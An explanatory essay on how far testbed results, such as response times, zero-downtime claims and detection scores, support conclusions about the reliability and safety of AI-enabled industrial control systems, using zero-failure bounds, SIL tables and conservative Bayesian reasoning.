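# What testbed results can and cannot show about the reliability of AI-enabled industrial control systems

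## Industrial control systems, AI components and testbeds

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and software that run a physical process, such as a waterworks, a chemical plant or a factory line. Engineers have begun to add artificial intelligence to these systems, mostly to detect faults and intrusions, forecast wear and suggest better settings. Researchers rarely try these additions on a working plant. Instead, they build a testbed, which is a simulated, virtual or small physical stand-in for the plant, and publish results such as response times, throughput, detection scores and sometimes a statement that there was no downtime. How much these results show about a real plant depends on which parts of it the testbed reproduces.

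### The control loop and the layers above it

An industrial control system might keep the water in a tank at two metres. A sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer built for this work, reads the measurement. The PLC compares it with the target, or set-point, and opens or closes a valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. The level changes, the sensor registers the change, and the loop repeats.

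*PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language-model agents can do with access to a PLC, describes the controller as repeating a scan in which it reads the inputs, evaluates the control logic using stored state and operator settings, and sends new commands. Most deployed PLCs follow the programming standard IEC 61131-3 and run in this synchronous cycle, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026). The cycle affects every timing figure because a command that arrives just after the PLC has read its inputs waits for the next scan, so the time the same command takes can vary solely with when it arrives.

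The control loop has further layers above it, usually described with the Purdue model. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) sets out the model level by level. Sensors and actuators are at Level 0 and PLCs at Level 1. Operator screens, alarms and control-room workstations are at Level 2, and the systems that manage production are at Level 3. The supervisory part is often called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. A buffer zone is supposed to filter all traffic between these levels and the company's office network, though Conti and colleagues add that real sites rarely follow this rule. The model also has a separate safety zone, which in many hazardous plants holds a safety instrumented system. This system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when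 the process crosses a limit.

The two sides of the buffer have different network requirements. An office network needs high throughput and can tolerate delays. Industrial devices poll one another at regular intervals of seconds or milliseconds, so a late message is a serious problem even if the total volume is tiny. A report that leads with messages per second therefore emphasizes throughput, which matters more on the office side.

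### Where the AI sits

Companies mainly build AI into engineering tools, where it helps people select equipment and write control programs, or connect it to the control logic through a vendor's interface. In most plants it does not operate equipment directly, and *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* describes its role as decision support. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh (2026), in *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research*, list predictive maintenance, process optimisation, quality inspection, energy management and security among its uses.

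The consequences of an AI error depend on how directly the AI's output controls the plant. An anomaly detector only reads data. If it misses a fault, operators lose a warning, and if it raises a false alarm, they lose time, but the control loop keeps running in both cases. Much the same is true of a model that predicts when a pump will wear out. In set-point optimisation, the AI sets the target and an ordinary PLC holds the process there, so a bad target can put the plant in a dangerous state even when the PLC works correctly. Under direct control, the AI's output moves the actuator itself, and a late output can be as harmful as a wrong one.

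Language-model agents, which call tools and act over several steps, appear at more than one of these distances. *RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that help power-grid operators respond to combined cyber and physical emergencies. It rules out closed-loop grid control by a language model and requires an operator to confirm any high-impact action. Other researchers have the model write the control program, so the AI is no longer involved when the plant runs. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs on simulated equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.96% of the easy cases and 24.51% of the hard ones, which involve a wider scope of control dependencies. *PLCWorld* scores task success and safety violations separately, which is good practice because a program can complete its task and still do something dangerous on the way.

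### Reliability and its neighbours

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job for a stated time under stated conditions. Availability is the share of time it can do that job. A controller that crashes once a day and restarts within a second has poor reliability but an availability above 99.99%. A system is safe if the risk of harm to people and surroundings stays below a level that those responsible have accepted. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions differ from what the designers expected, and security is the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

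Availability, security and safety do not always go together in practice. In 2017, an unscheduled shutdown at a Saudi petrochemical plant led to the discovery of malware called TRITON. Conti and colleagues report that it reprogrammed PLCs used for safety and caused them to enter a failed state. The plant lost availability and its safety controllers were not secure, but stopping is usually the safe way for a process of this kind to fail. If the tampering had disabled the controllers without stopping production, the plant would have maintained full uptime while running without its last protection.

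Conti and colleagues rank availability first among the security needs of industrial systems, partly because, they argue, it can guarantee human safety. That argument is reasonable for the availability of data, such as their example of a nuclear reactor's core temperature, which operators must be able to see, but it does not apply to the plant's uptime.

### Kinds of testbed

Ani, Watson and colleagues (2019) sort testbeds into physical, semi-physical and software-based in *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds*. Bhattacharya, Hyder and Govindarasu (2022) use the categories physical, simulated, virtual and hybrid in *ICS-CTM2*, a scheme for grading testbeds. Readers judging a result mainly need to know which parts of the testbed were real.

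A pure simulation uses software in place of the process, the controller and the network, so a valve sticks only if someone has written sticking into the model. The experimenter also controls time. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes language-model agents that regulate the temperature of a pair of small laboratory heaters. Varying starting conditions and output delays caused problems in the first trials, which used the physical heaters. The researchers then moved to an emulated system and paused it at a fixed 30-second interval to give the model time to answer. They hold that this did not compromise control fidelity. That may be fair as a claim about repeatable experiments, but a real process keeps running while the model computes its answer.

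A virtual PLC adds realism because the control program runs in a genuine PLC runtime, but the runtime is on an ordinary computer and the process is usually still simulated. *SRLR* (2025), which presents a method for detecting attacks on PLCs, estimates the method's overhead in "real-world industrial environments". The estimate comes from running OpenPLC, an open-source software PLC, with randomised sensor values. Collecting a sample took 1.44 milliseconds on average, and detection added 1.91 milliseconds. These figures may be accurate for the software, but the test involved no factory network or plant controller. Where a site plans to use virtual PLCs in production, the virtual PLC is itself the product under test. CERN openlab's *Industrial Edge-Cloud and AI-based Agents* describes a testbed of this kind, for profiling virtual PLCs on industrial edge devices, a cloud platform and local servers.

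With hardware in the loop, a real controller runs against a simulated process. In a nuclear power example, *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) moves one function, such as control of the water level in a steam generator, from a full-scope plant simulator to an industrial PLC. The experiment then includes real device and protocol behaviour, while the plant's physics remains simulated. The hardware can also be much simpler. *ProvICS* (2026), an intrusion-detection study, connects a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to one workstation that hosts the simulated reactor, the emulated network and the supervisory software.

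The last type of testbed is the pilot plant, a small physical process with real water or real parts. The best-known example is SWaT, a small water-treatment system whose data many detection studies use. Even a physical testbed can lack important parts of a plant. *RISK* (2026), a method for finding situations from which a plant can no longer recover, used a miniature factory and two hybrids in which real PLCs controlled simulated processes. None of the three had an independently engineered safety or emergency-shutdown system. In a real plant, such a system might stop an attack that ruins the process on the testbed. A testbed run that ends well also gives no evidence about whether the shutdown system would have worked.

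Researchers have good reasons to accept these gaps. Attacks and injected faults could damage a live plant, and owners are reluctant to share data that might expose trade secrets or weaknesses. *ICSSIM* (2022) presents a toolkit for building virtual testbeds and gives as an advantage that people can train and test AI detectors without risking interruptions or catastrophes in industry. Experimenters can also introduce disturbances at will. *An Industrial Control System Cybersecurity Performance Testbed* (Candell, Zimmerman and Stouffer, 2015) describes a plan at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to add artificial delay, jitter and noise to the network and measure the effect on the process. Testbeds are also very useful for exposing faulty designs. A design that misses its deadline on an idle workstation will probably miss it in a plant too, and an afternoon of testing is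 enough to find that out.

### How often anyone checked the testbed

A favourable testbed result needs more support than an unfavourable one, because it depends on how closely the testbed resembles the plant. Ani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on security testbeds, found by a search covering 2008 to 2018, for evidence that the builders had evaluated their testbeds. They distinguish between verification, validation and accreditation. Verification means checking whether the testbed meets its builders' specification. Validation means checking whether it correctly represents the real system for its intended use, and accreditation is official certification that it is acceptable for that use.

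Of the 41 papers reviewed, 23 (56.10%) contained no mention of evaluation of any kind. Six checked the testbed against its builders' own requirements. Eight compared it with a standard or a reference model, which shows that the right components are connected in the right order but is little evidence that a simulated tank fills like a real one. Two relied on comparison with earlier work. Only one (2.44%) compared its testbed with a real control system, and none reported accreditation. Fidelity, the closeness of the testbed to a real system, was the most discussed characteristic, appearing in 41.46% of the papers, but it seems to have been harder to measure.

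In the same review, the most common purposes of the 41 testbeds were analysing attacks (63.41%) and testing defences (56.10%). Only one had performance or quality of service among its design objectives. Ani and colleagues warn that a set-up can be valid for one objective and not for another, so a latency figure from a testbed built to study attacks needs separate justification.

There is little evidence that practice has improved in the seven years since the review, though it may have. Bhattacharya and colleagues graded eight known testbeds from 0 to 3, and none reached the top level for fidelity or for scale, meaning the capacity to grow in function and size. These grades need some caution, because the water-treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, a physical plant, got a 1 for fidelity, the level the scheme assigns to simulated processes. The scheme also grades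 how testbeds are built, not how closely they match a plant's behaviour. More recently, Alqahtani and Hammoudeh listed the shortage of datasets from real operational traffic and the difficulty of validating AI-driven security tools among the field's persistent problems.

### Three published reports

Alqahtani, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing SCADA Security in Critical Infrastructure*, simulated a SCADA system using data from a small Swiss research turbine, then attacked the simulated system. Assiri (2026), in *Federated and Secure Artificial Intelligence as a Driver of Operational Excellence*, simulated a factory in which machines learn a shared control model without pooling their raw data. The table compares the figures reported in these two studies with those for RESILAGENT.

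| Report | Set-up | Length of run | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani and colleagues | Simulated SCADA system with data from a 6 kW wind turbine | Not stated for the attack tests | 99% detection accuracy; detection within 5 seconds; recovery "within seconds" of a message flood |
| Assiri | Simulated manufacturing cells with emulated edge computers | 150 or more training rounds; no clock time | 38 ms mean latency; 610 parts an hour; 92.8% decision accuracy |
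| Kekatos and colleagues | About 500 lines of Python on a laptop, with standard model power grids | Under five minutes | Detection score of 0.82, or 0.838 with a second data source; 48 microseconds per detection; about 17 seconds per decision |

The turbine data were recorded over 18 months and contain 39.7 million records, but the paper does not report how long the defended system ran under attack. The flooding attack sent a little over 100 messages a second. One of the false readings put the wind speed at 991.2 metres per second, which a one-line rule would catch. Alqahtani and colleagues also injected subtler false data and credit the learned models with finding it.

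Assiri acknowledges having neither physically deployed the design nor experimentally run the attacks it is meant to resist. Kekatos and colleagues call their benchmark a proxy evaluation and say it does not validate deployment on a national grid. Their detection score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen normal sample; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They also tested whether the simulated grid would survive the loss of any single element, a check that took about 250 milliseconds. None of the 15 cases produced an overload, so the test measured the check's speed but not its ability to catch an overload.

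None of the three gives an uptime figure over a stated period. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) follows better practice in its tests of a detector that runs inside the PLC itself. The researchers set the PLC's cycle to 50 milliseconds and logged it for 24 hours with the detector and again without it. The run without the detector gave 1,728,000 observations with a mean of 50.04 milliseconds. Readers can check that count, because it equals 20 cycles a second for 24 hours.

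### From a testbed report to "safe in a plant"

The following example is invented and tidier than any published report, which makes it easier to examine the inference from test results to safety. Three virtual PLCs control a simulated tank for 72 hours, while an AI component flags anomalies and adjusts the set-point. The experimenters inject 20 faults, and the system handles all of them. They time 10,000 commands and find a mean response time of 45 milliseconds and a maximum of 180, against a deadline of 200. The system has a capacity of 1,000 messages a second. The AI component scores highly on anomaly detection, and the report's conclusion is "no downtime". Someone then proposes installing the system in a real water works, arguing that the tests have shown it to be safe.

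Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The figures are correct for this run.
2. The run was large enough for the figures to hold on the testbed in general.
3. What holds on the testbed will hold in the plant.
4. A plant in which it holds is safe.

A measured response time depends on where the clock starts and stops, and whether a fault counts as "handled" depends on who set the criterion. Published reports sometimes slip on such definitions. Assiri defines average cycle time as a ratio of actual to target duration, which has no unit, and then reports it as 31.8 seconds. The 17-second decision time for RESILAGENT is an estimate for deployment. The timed run took 255 seconds, from which Kekatos and colleagues subtracted the time spent retraining a detector, and they disclosed and explained the subtraction. A sound measurement can also be judged against the wrong standard. *Enabling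 End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) reports a latency of 1.29 milliseconds within the control network of SIMPLE-ICS, a virtual testbed, and calls this well within acceptable bounds, although the same sentence puts the typical requirement for safety-critical operations below one millisecond.

The invented report contains at least three sample sizes, so there is no single answer to whether it had enough data. Ten thousand commands are enough to estimate the mean response time fairly precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about the one command in a million that arrives late. Twenty faults are few, and 72 hours is short compared with the decades that some control systems stay in service.

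More hours on the same tank would help with that but would not make the test more representative. The 20 faults are the ones the experimenters thought of, in proportions they chose. A plant has its own operational profile, which is the mix of conditions and demands it operates under and how often each occurs. It also has silted pipes, drifting sensors and night shifts. Running a simulation for longer does not add faults it leaves out, such as a sticking valve.

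Even if the testbed figures hold exactly in the real works, they measure only speed, capacity, detection and uptime. A tank can overflow because the set-point was wrong or the level sensor had failed, even while all three PLCs run without interruption and answer every command in 45 milliseconds. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on safeguards such as a separate high-level switch that shuts the inlet valve, and the invented report does not mention one.

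## Runs without failure or downtime

The invented tank test ran for 72 hours with no stoppages, no mishandled faults among the 20 injected and no late commands among the 10,000 timed. This is evidence of reliability. From it we can calculate an upper limit on how often the system might still fail, which is high when the run is short.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). A controller that fails once a day on average has about a 5% chance of getting through 72 hours cleanly, and one that fails more often has a smaller chance. By convention, engineers reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that survives, they set e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 and solve for λ:

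λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T failures an hour. For the 72-hour tank test, which had no failures, the limit is 0.042 failures an hour, or about one a day. The test result is therefore barely consistent with a controller that fails daily.

The three virtual PLCs can be counted separately only if they fail independently. Counting them this way gives 216 controller-hours and a limit of one failure every three days for each. If they run the same program on the same tank, a mistake in the program can stop all three at once, and the test provides much closer to 72 hours of evidence than to 216.

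The same reasoning works for events that the system either handles or does not. If it fails on each demand with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 20 injected faults this comes to 13.9%, so the system might mishandle one fault in seven. For the 10,000 punctual commands it is about 0.03%, so a controller that sends one command a second could send about 26 late ones a day.

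In the classical sense, the "95%" here means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, explains. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That claim needs a prior, meaning a view of how likely the various rates were before the test began.

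Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, under a prior representing near-total ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After its 72-hour run, the tank system would have a 50% chance of lasting another 72 hours and less than a 1% chance of lasting a year. This is probably too pessimistic for a controller built from familiar parts, since something is already known about the reliability of PLCs. But a more optimistic forecast has to rest on evidence or assumptions beyond the 72-hour run.

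### Safety integrity levels and the tests they imply

The amount of evidence needed depends on the reliability target. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective function that rarely has to act, such as a high-level cut-off, each level is a band of average probabilities that the function fails dangerously on demand. For a function that acts often or continuously, each level is a band of dangerous failure rates per hour. The table gives the bands and the failure-free evidence that the two formulas require for the weakest claim in each.

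| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Running time without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The 20 faults in the tank test are fewer than the 29 demands needed for SIL 1, even if all of them count as fair demands. One failure would raise the requirement to 46. The 72 hours fall further short, by a factor of about 4,000.

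Nobody will run a controller for the 34 years in the table before installing it, but an automated rig can easily run 299 demands, or even 2,995. The number of tests therefore need not be the obstacle for a protective function with a modest reliability target. IEC 61508 seems inconsistent about probabilistic testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, while another recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

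### What the formulas assume

Both formulas are valid only if the test is a fair sample of future operation. This requires tests that are independent of one another, a constant failure rate, an unchanging system, detection of every failure, and demands that follow the plant's operational profile. A scripted testbed run can violate all five conditions.

Suppose the 20 faults were four scripts run five times each. In a deterministic simulation, each rerun of a script repeats the first run exactly, so the experimenters have only four results. The upper limit on the failure probability rises from 13.9% to 53%. Even that limit is optimistic, because it assumes the four scripts are a random draw from the faults a plant would meet. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that a test case must occur in testing with the same probability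 as in real operation. They add that a test case for a control program can be a whole history of changing input values. A valve that sticks while the tank is nearly full is therefore a different case from one that sticks while the tank is half empty.

The 10,000 commands have a similar problem, because late commands tend to come in bunches. A period of network congestion delays many in a row. If the network was never congested during the test, the 10,000 successes are closer to one observation of a quiet network than to 10,000 independent observations. Salako and Zhao also mention software whose internal state is corrupted after a first failure, which makes the next failure more likely.

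If a system's failure rate changes with the time since its last restart, repeating short runs cannot show how reliable it will be in longer ones. For example, an unsigned 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days. If the control software mishandles the overflow, 72-hour runs that each begin with a restart will never reach the fault, even though a thousand of them would add up to more than eight years of failure-free operation.

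Failures also go uncounted if nobody can tell that they occurred. They are hard to detect when the component under test intervenes in the process. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a safety monitor that brakes a car. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct, usually with a model, what would have happened without it. The same difficulty arises when an AI component lowers a tank's set-point and the tank does not overflow, because it might not have overflowed anyway.

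When test outcomes may be correlated, a long run of tests without failure can eventually reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and who wants to claim SIL 4. The assessor also suspects that the outcomes may be positively correlated, meaning that successes occur together for some shared reason. At first, clean tests raise the assessor's worst-case confidence in the claim. After enough of them, that confidence starts to fall, because it seems increasingly likely that the tests are easy or that the checking procedure misses failures. The effect depends on the worst-case method of calculation, and it disappears if there is a real chance that the system contains no faults. Still, most engineers would recognise the reasoning, because they would eventually doubt a test rig that never detected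 a problem.

### The two papers of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system met the most demanding reliability targets. Much of the motivation came from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, that their work began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours or cycles.

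In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years.

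They then ask whether debugging offers a shortcut. If each repair makes the program more reliable, it may be possible to fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding just the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

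Their third criticism concerns redundancy. Three moderately reliable versions of a program, written separately, form an extremely reliable system if they vote on each output and fail independently. But tests cannot establish independence at this level of reliability. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independent versions would produce.

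Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by examining the other kinds of evidence that might replace test hours. They find each too weak for the highest targets. In their data from debugging a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The ratio rose because frequent faults show up early and get fixed. The remaining faults are rare and slow to find, and removing one improves the program only slightly. In one set of large systems that they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

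The extreme figures concern what Butler and Finelli call ultrareliability, meaning fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, and most functions in an industrial plant have weaker targets. Yet the argument still applies to continuous control at much weaker targets, since demonstrating even 10⁻⁵ failures an hour takes 34 years of running without a failure. Protective functions that act on demand need much less testing. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need ultra-high reliability. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection has to provide any further reliability the plant needs.

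### More copies and faster clocks

Simulation can shorten the testing. Eighteen copies of the simulated tank, each running at 100 times real speed, would log over 300,000 hours in a week, or the 34 years that SIL 1 requires in continuous mode. Simulation saves even more time for functions that act on demand. If the tank takes 20 minutes to approach an overflow, a simulation at the same speed takes 12 seconds, and one computer can run the 2,995 demands for SIL 3 in about ten hours.

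Butler and Finelli anticipated this reply and partly agreed with it. They calculated the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion mission if each test input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, but one that receives an input once a month needs only 16 days. They cautioned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking whether an output is right can take longer than producing it. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are also limited because they cannot run faster than the physical PLC's clock.

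These are practical difficulties, and cheaper computing has eased some of them since 1993. The objection that remains has nothing to do with speed. Divide the plant's failures into those that the simulator can produce and those that it cannot:

plant failure rate = rate of failures the simulator can produce + rate of failures it cannot

If the simulator models the first kind correctly, more simulated hours push the limit on the first term towards zero. They do not change the second term, which includes the sticking valve that nobody modelled. Extra copies do not help either, because they all omit the same thing. Random error shrinks as the sample grows because the errors in different observations partly cancel, but an error that every observation shares does not cancel.

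Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to quantify this. The engineer estimates the probability that a modelling assumption holds and treats the system as failing if the assumption is false. If the engineer is 95% sure that the simulator contains every fault that matters, no number of simulated hours can raise confidence in the plant above 95%. To raise it further, the engineer needs evidence about the simulator itself, such as comparisons with a real process. A later section reviews the results of such comparisons.

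### Operating history

Hours in real plants do not have this defect, and they can accumulate quickly. If 1,000 identical controllers are in service, together they log the 34 years for SIL 1 in less than two weeks, and the 3,400 years for SIL 3 in about three and a half years. IEC 61508 recognises "proven in use" arguments of this sort. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable complex products exist and that records from many copies demonstrate their reliability. Their example is the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

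A long, accurately reported service record is probably the best evidence available for the reliability of a standard PLC. This kind of evidence transfers poorly to an AI component, because reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. A detector trained on one waterworks' data and then retrained for the next is arguably a new product each time, even if the vendor sells it under the same name.

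Zhao and colleagues calculated how much further evidence is needed after a system changes. In their vehicle example, an assessor with strong prior confidence needs 69 million miles without a fatality to claim, at 95% confidence, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. If the manufacturer then updates the software, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million further miles. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed. One reason is that the strong prior confidence applied to the old version, and it carries over to the new one only through the claim that the new one is no worse. A vendor who retrains a model every month, without a strong argument that each version is at least as good as the last, may never accumulate a usable operating history.

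### Conservative Bayesian inference

The reasoning so far has relied almost entirely on the test, but engineers usually know more about the system. They may have verified the logic of a shutdown function, or built a dozen like it. Bayesian inference lets them combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence for that much detail, so engineers have to invent some of it, and their inventions can largely determine the result.

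Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the choice of prior can affect the number of tests required. They ask how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that a system will handle the next 46 without failure. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely and so looks neutral, the answer is 4,602. When they keep only the amount of probability this prior puts in each of three ranges and assume the worst about everything else, the answer rises to 46,861. The difference of about 42,000 demands comes from dropping the uniform prior's assumption about how probability is spread within each range.

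Assuming the worst about whatever the assessor has not justified is the idea of conservative Bayesian inference. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor supplies a goal ε for the failure probability and a confidence θ that the system meets it. For failure-free tests and a claim p weaker than the goal, the worst case has a simple form. All the favourable belief sits exactly at ε, where the system only just meets its goal, and all the unfavourable belief sits just above p, where it only just misses the claim. These are the two possibilities that clean tests find hardest to tell apart. After n demands without failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is no greater than p is at least

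θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose a function shuts the tank's inlet valve when the level gets too high. Its designers aimed for one failure in 10,000 demands, so ε is 10⁻⁴. The claim is at most one failure in 1,000, so p is 10⁻³, the threshold of SIL 3. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the designers met their goal, the formula gives 95% confidence in the claim after 830 demands without a failure, compared with 2,995 by the classical method. With weaker prior confidence, the formula requires more demands than the classical method: 3,270 at 50% and 5,710 at 10%.

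The formula also shows what the 20 faults in the tank test would contribute. Starting from 90%, they raise the assessor's confidence to 90.2%.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the track record of similar systems that passed similar verification. Under a rule given by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts from ignorance and sees n successful projects out of n should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% requires eight earlier projects that all met the same goal. Establishing from testing alone that one of them met a goal of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. A simple cut-off built from long-established parts might have that kind of history. I doubt that any AI component for industrial control does yet, though a thoroughly checked safety function placed around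 the AI could.

The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the goal ε, however many tests run without failure, because the assessor has given no reason to believe anything stronger. In the comparison with the uniform prior, two failures raise the required number of demands from 46,861 to 75,760. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper covers software that acts on demand, and they warn that continuous operation may behave differently. The worst case for one question is not the worst case for another, so an assessor who reuses a "conservative" prior for a new question can be too optimistic.

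### What "no downtime" means

The tank report's conclusion, "no downtime", is a statement about availability. A common availability target is 99.999%, which allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year, or 2.6 seconds over 72 hours. The tank system had no downtime, so it may appear to have met the target.

Whether the 72-hour run supports 99.999% availability depends on how long an outage lasts, which a run without outages cannot measure. Suppose each failure takes five minutes to clear. At the usual 95% confidence, the run cannot rule out about one failure a day, so it supports an availability of only about 99.65%, or some 30 hours of downtime a year. To support 99.999%, the system would have to run for nearly three years without a failure. A system with ten five-minute outages a year would have about ten times the downtime the target allows, yet it would have a 92% chance of running for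 72 hours without a failure.

But if a restart takes one second, three and a half days without failure are enough to support 99.999% availability, because the target permits a failure about every 28 hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that in air traffic control, frequent short outages, or certain kinds of wrong output, are probably more dangerous than rare long outages. They suggest measuring availability for systems whose losses grow with the length of the outage, such as a telephone switch or an airline's booking system. They suggest measuring the rate of failures for a system that actively controls a dangerous process, and the probability of failure on demand for a shutdown system.

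The phrase also doesn't specify which component kept running. In the tank test, the AI component could have crashed in the first hour while the PLCs kept holding its last set-point, and the log would still show 72 hours of uninterrupted operation. Or the AI could have kept running on a frozen sensor reading and sent a useless new set-point every second. A monitor that checks only whether a program responds would count both cases as uptime.

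When a protective function shuts a plant down because a limit has been crossed, the plant loses production, but the function has worked correctly. A shutdown without a valid reason is called a spurious trip. It costs money and may create further risks during the restart. When the function fails to act on a real demand, there may be no downtime unless an accident follows. A downtime log does not distinguish the first two events and can miss the third. According to Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, even attempts to use such records conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions if the records do not separate false alarms from missed dangers.

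In the tank test, the experimenters injected 20 faults and the plant never stopped. If none of the faults was serious enough to require a shutdown, the test didn't show whether the shutdown function works. If at least one was, the plant should have stopped, and its uninterrupted run shows that the shutdown function failed.

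## Response times and throughput

In the tank test, a command counted as on time if the response took 200 milliseconds or less. Whether that was fast enough depends on what the timed interval included and how quickly the tank can become dangerous.

### What the clock covers

In the tank's control loop, it takes time for the sensor to register a change, for the network to carry the reading and then the command, and for the valve to move before the level begins to respond. An AI component adds time for inference, which is computing an output from the reading, and often for a person or further logic to decide what to do with that output. The full response time is the sum of these delays and any waiting between them, such as for the PLC's next scan.

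Reporting only inference time can make a slow system look fast. RESILAGENT takes 48 microseconds per detection but 17 seconds per decision, roughly 350,000 times as long. The 17 seconds doesn't include the time an operator takes to confirm the action.

In many plants, the slowest parts are thermal or mechanical. An article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining-industry magazine, estimates the response time of a protective function that closes a 450-millimetre shutdown valve when steam gets too hot:

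| Part of the chain | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Temperature sensor in its protective sleeve | 5–40 s |
| Logic | 0.5–1.5 s |
| Signal transmission | 0.5 s |
| Valve closure | 9–18 s |
| Total | 15–60 s |

The logic accounts for about 3% of the total response time at either end of the range. In a simulation where the thermometer and valve respond instantly, this function would have a response time of one or two seconds.

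### How long the process allows

The process safety time sets the deadline for a safety function. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. According to a webinar by the IET (2026), a professional body for engineers, the standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require the safety function to respond within this time.

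Part of the process safety time passes before the safety function can act. If a tank overflows 20 minutes after a failure but reaches its trip point only after 18, the sensor, logic and valve have a total of two minutes to respond. PTQ treats this remaining time as the key figure for design, and a speaker on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the process safety time only partly helpful for setting equipment requirements.

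Engineers compare the time available, called the process safety time, with the longest possible response time. ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, part of a Siemens controller manual, instructs them always to assume the maximum. Because the process safety time is uncertain, Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time* recommends that the function be able to finish within half of it. Equipment also slows down with age. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* gives the examples of a temperature sensor's sleeve and a valve exposed to fouling, and advises designers to allow for this slowing over the equipment's whole service life. A testbed with a clean sensor and a new valve will tend to show a shorter response time than the plant will have in ten years.

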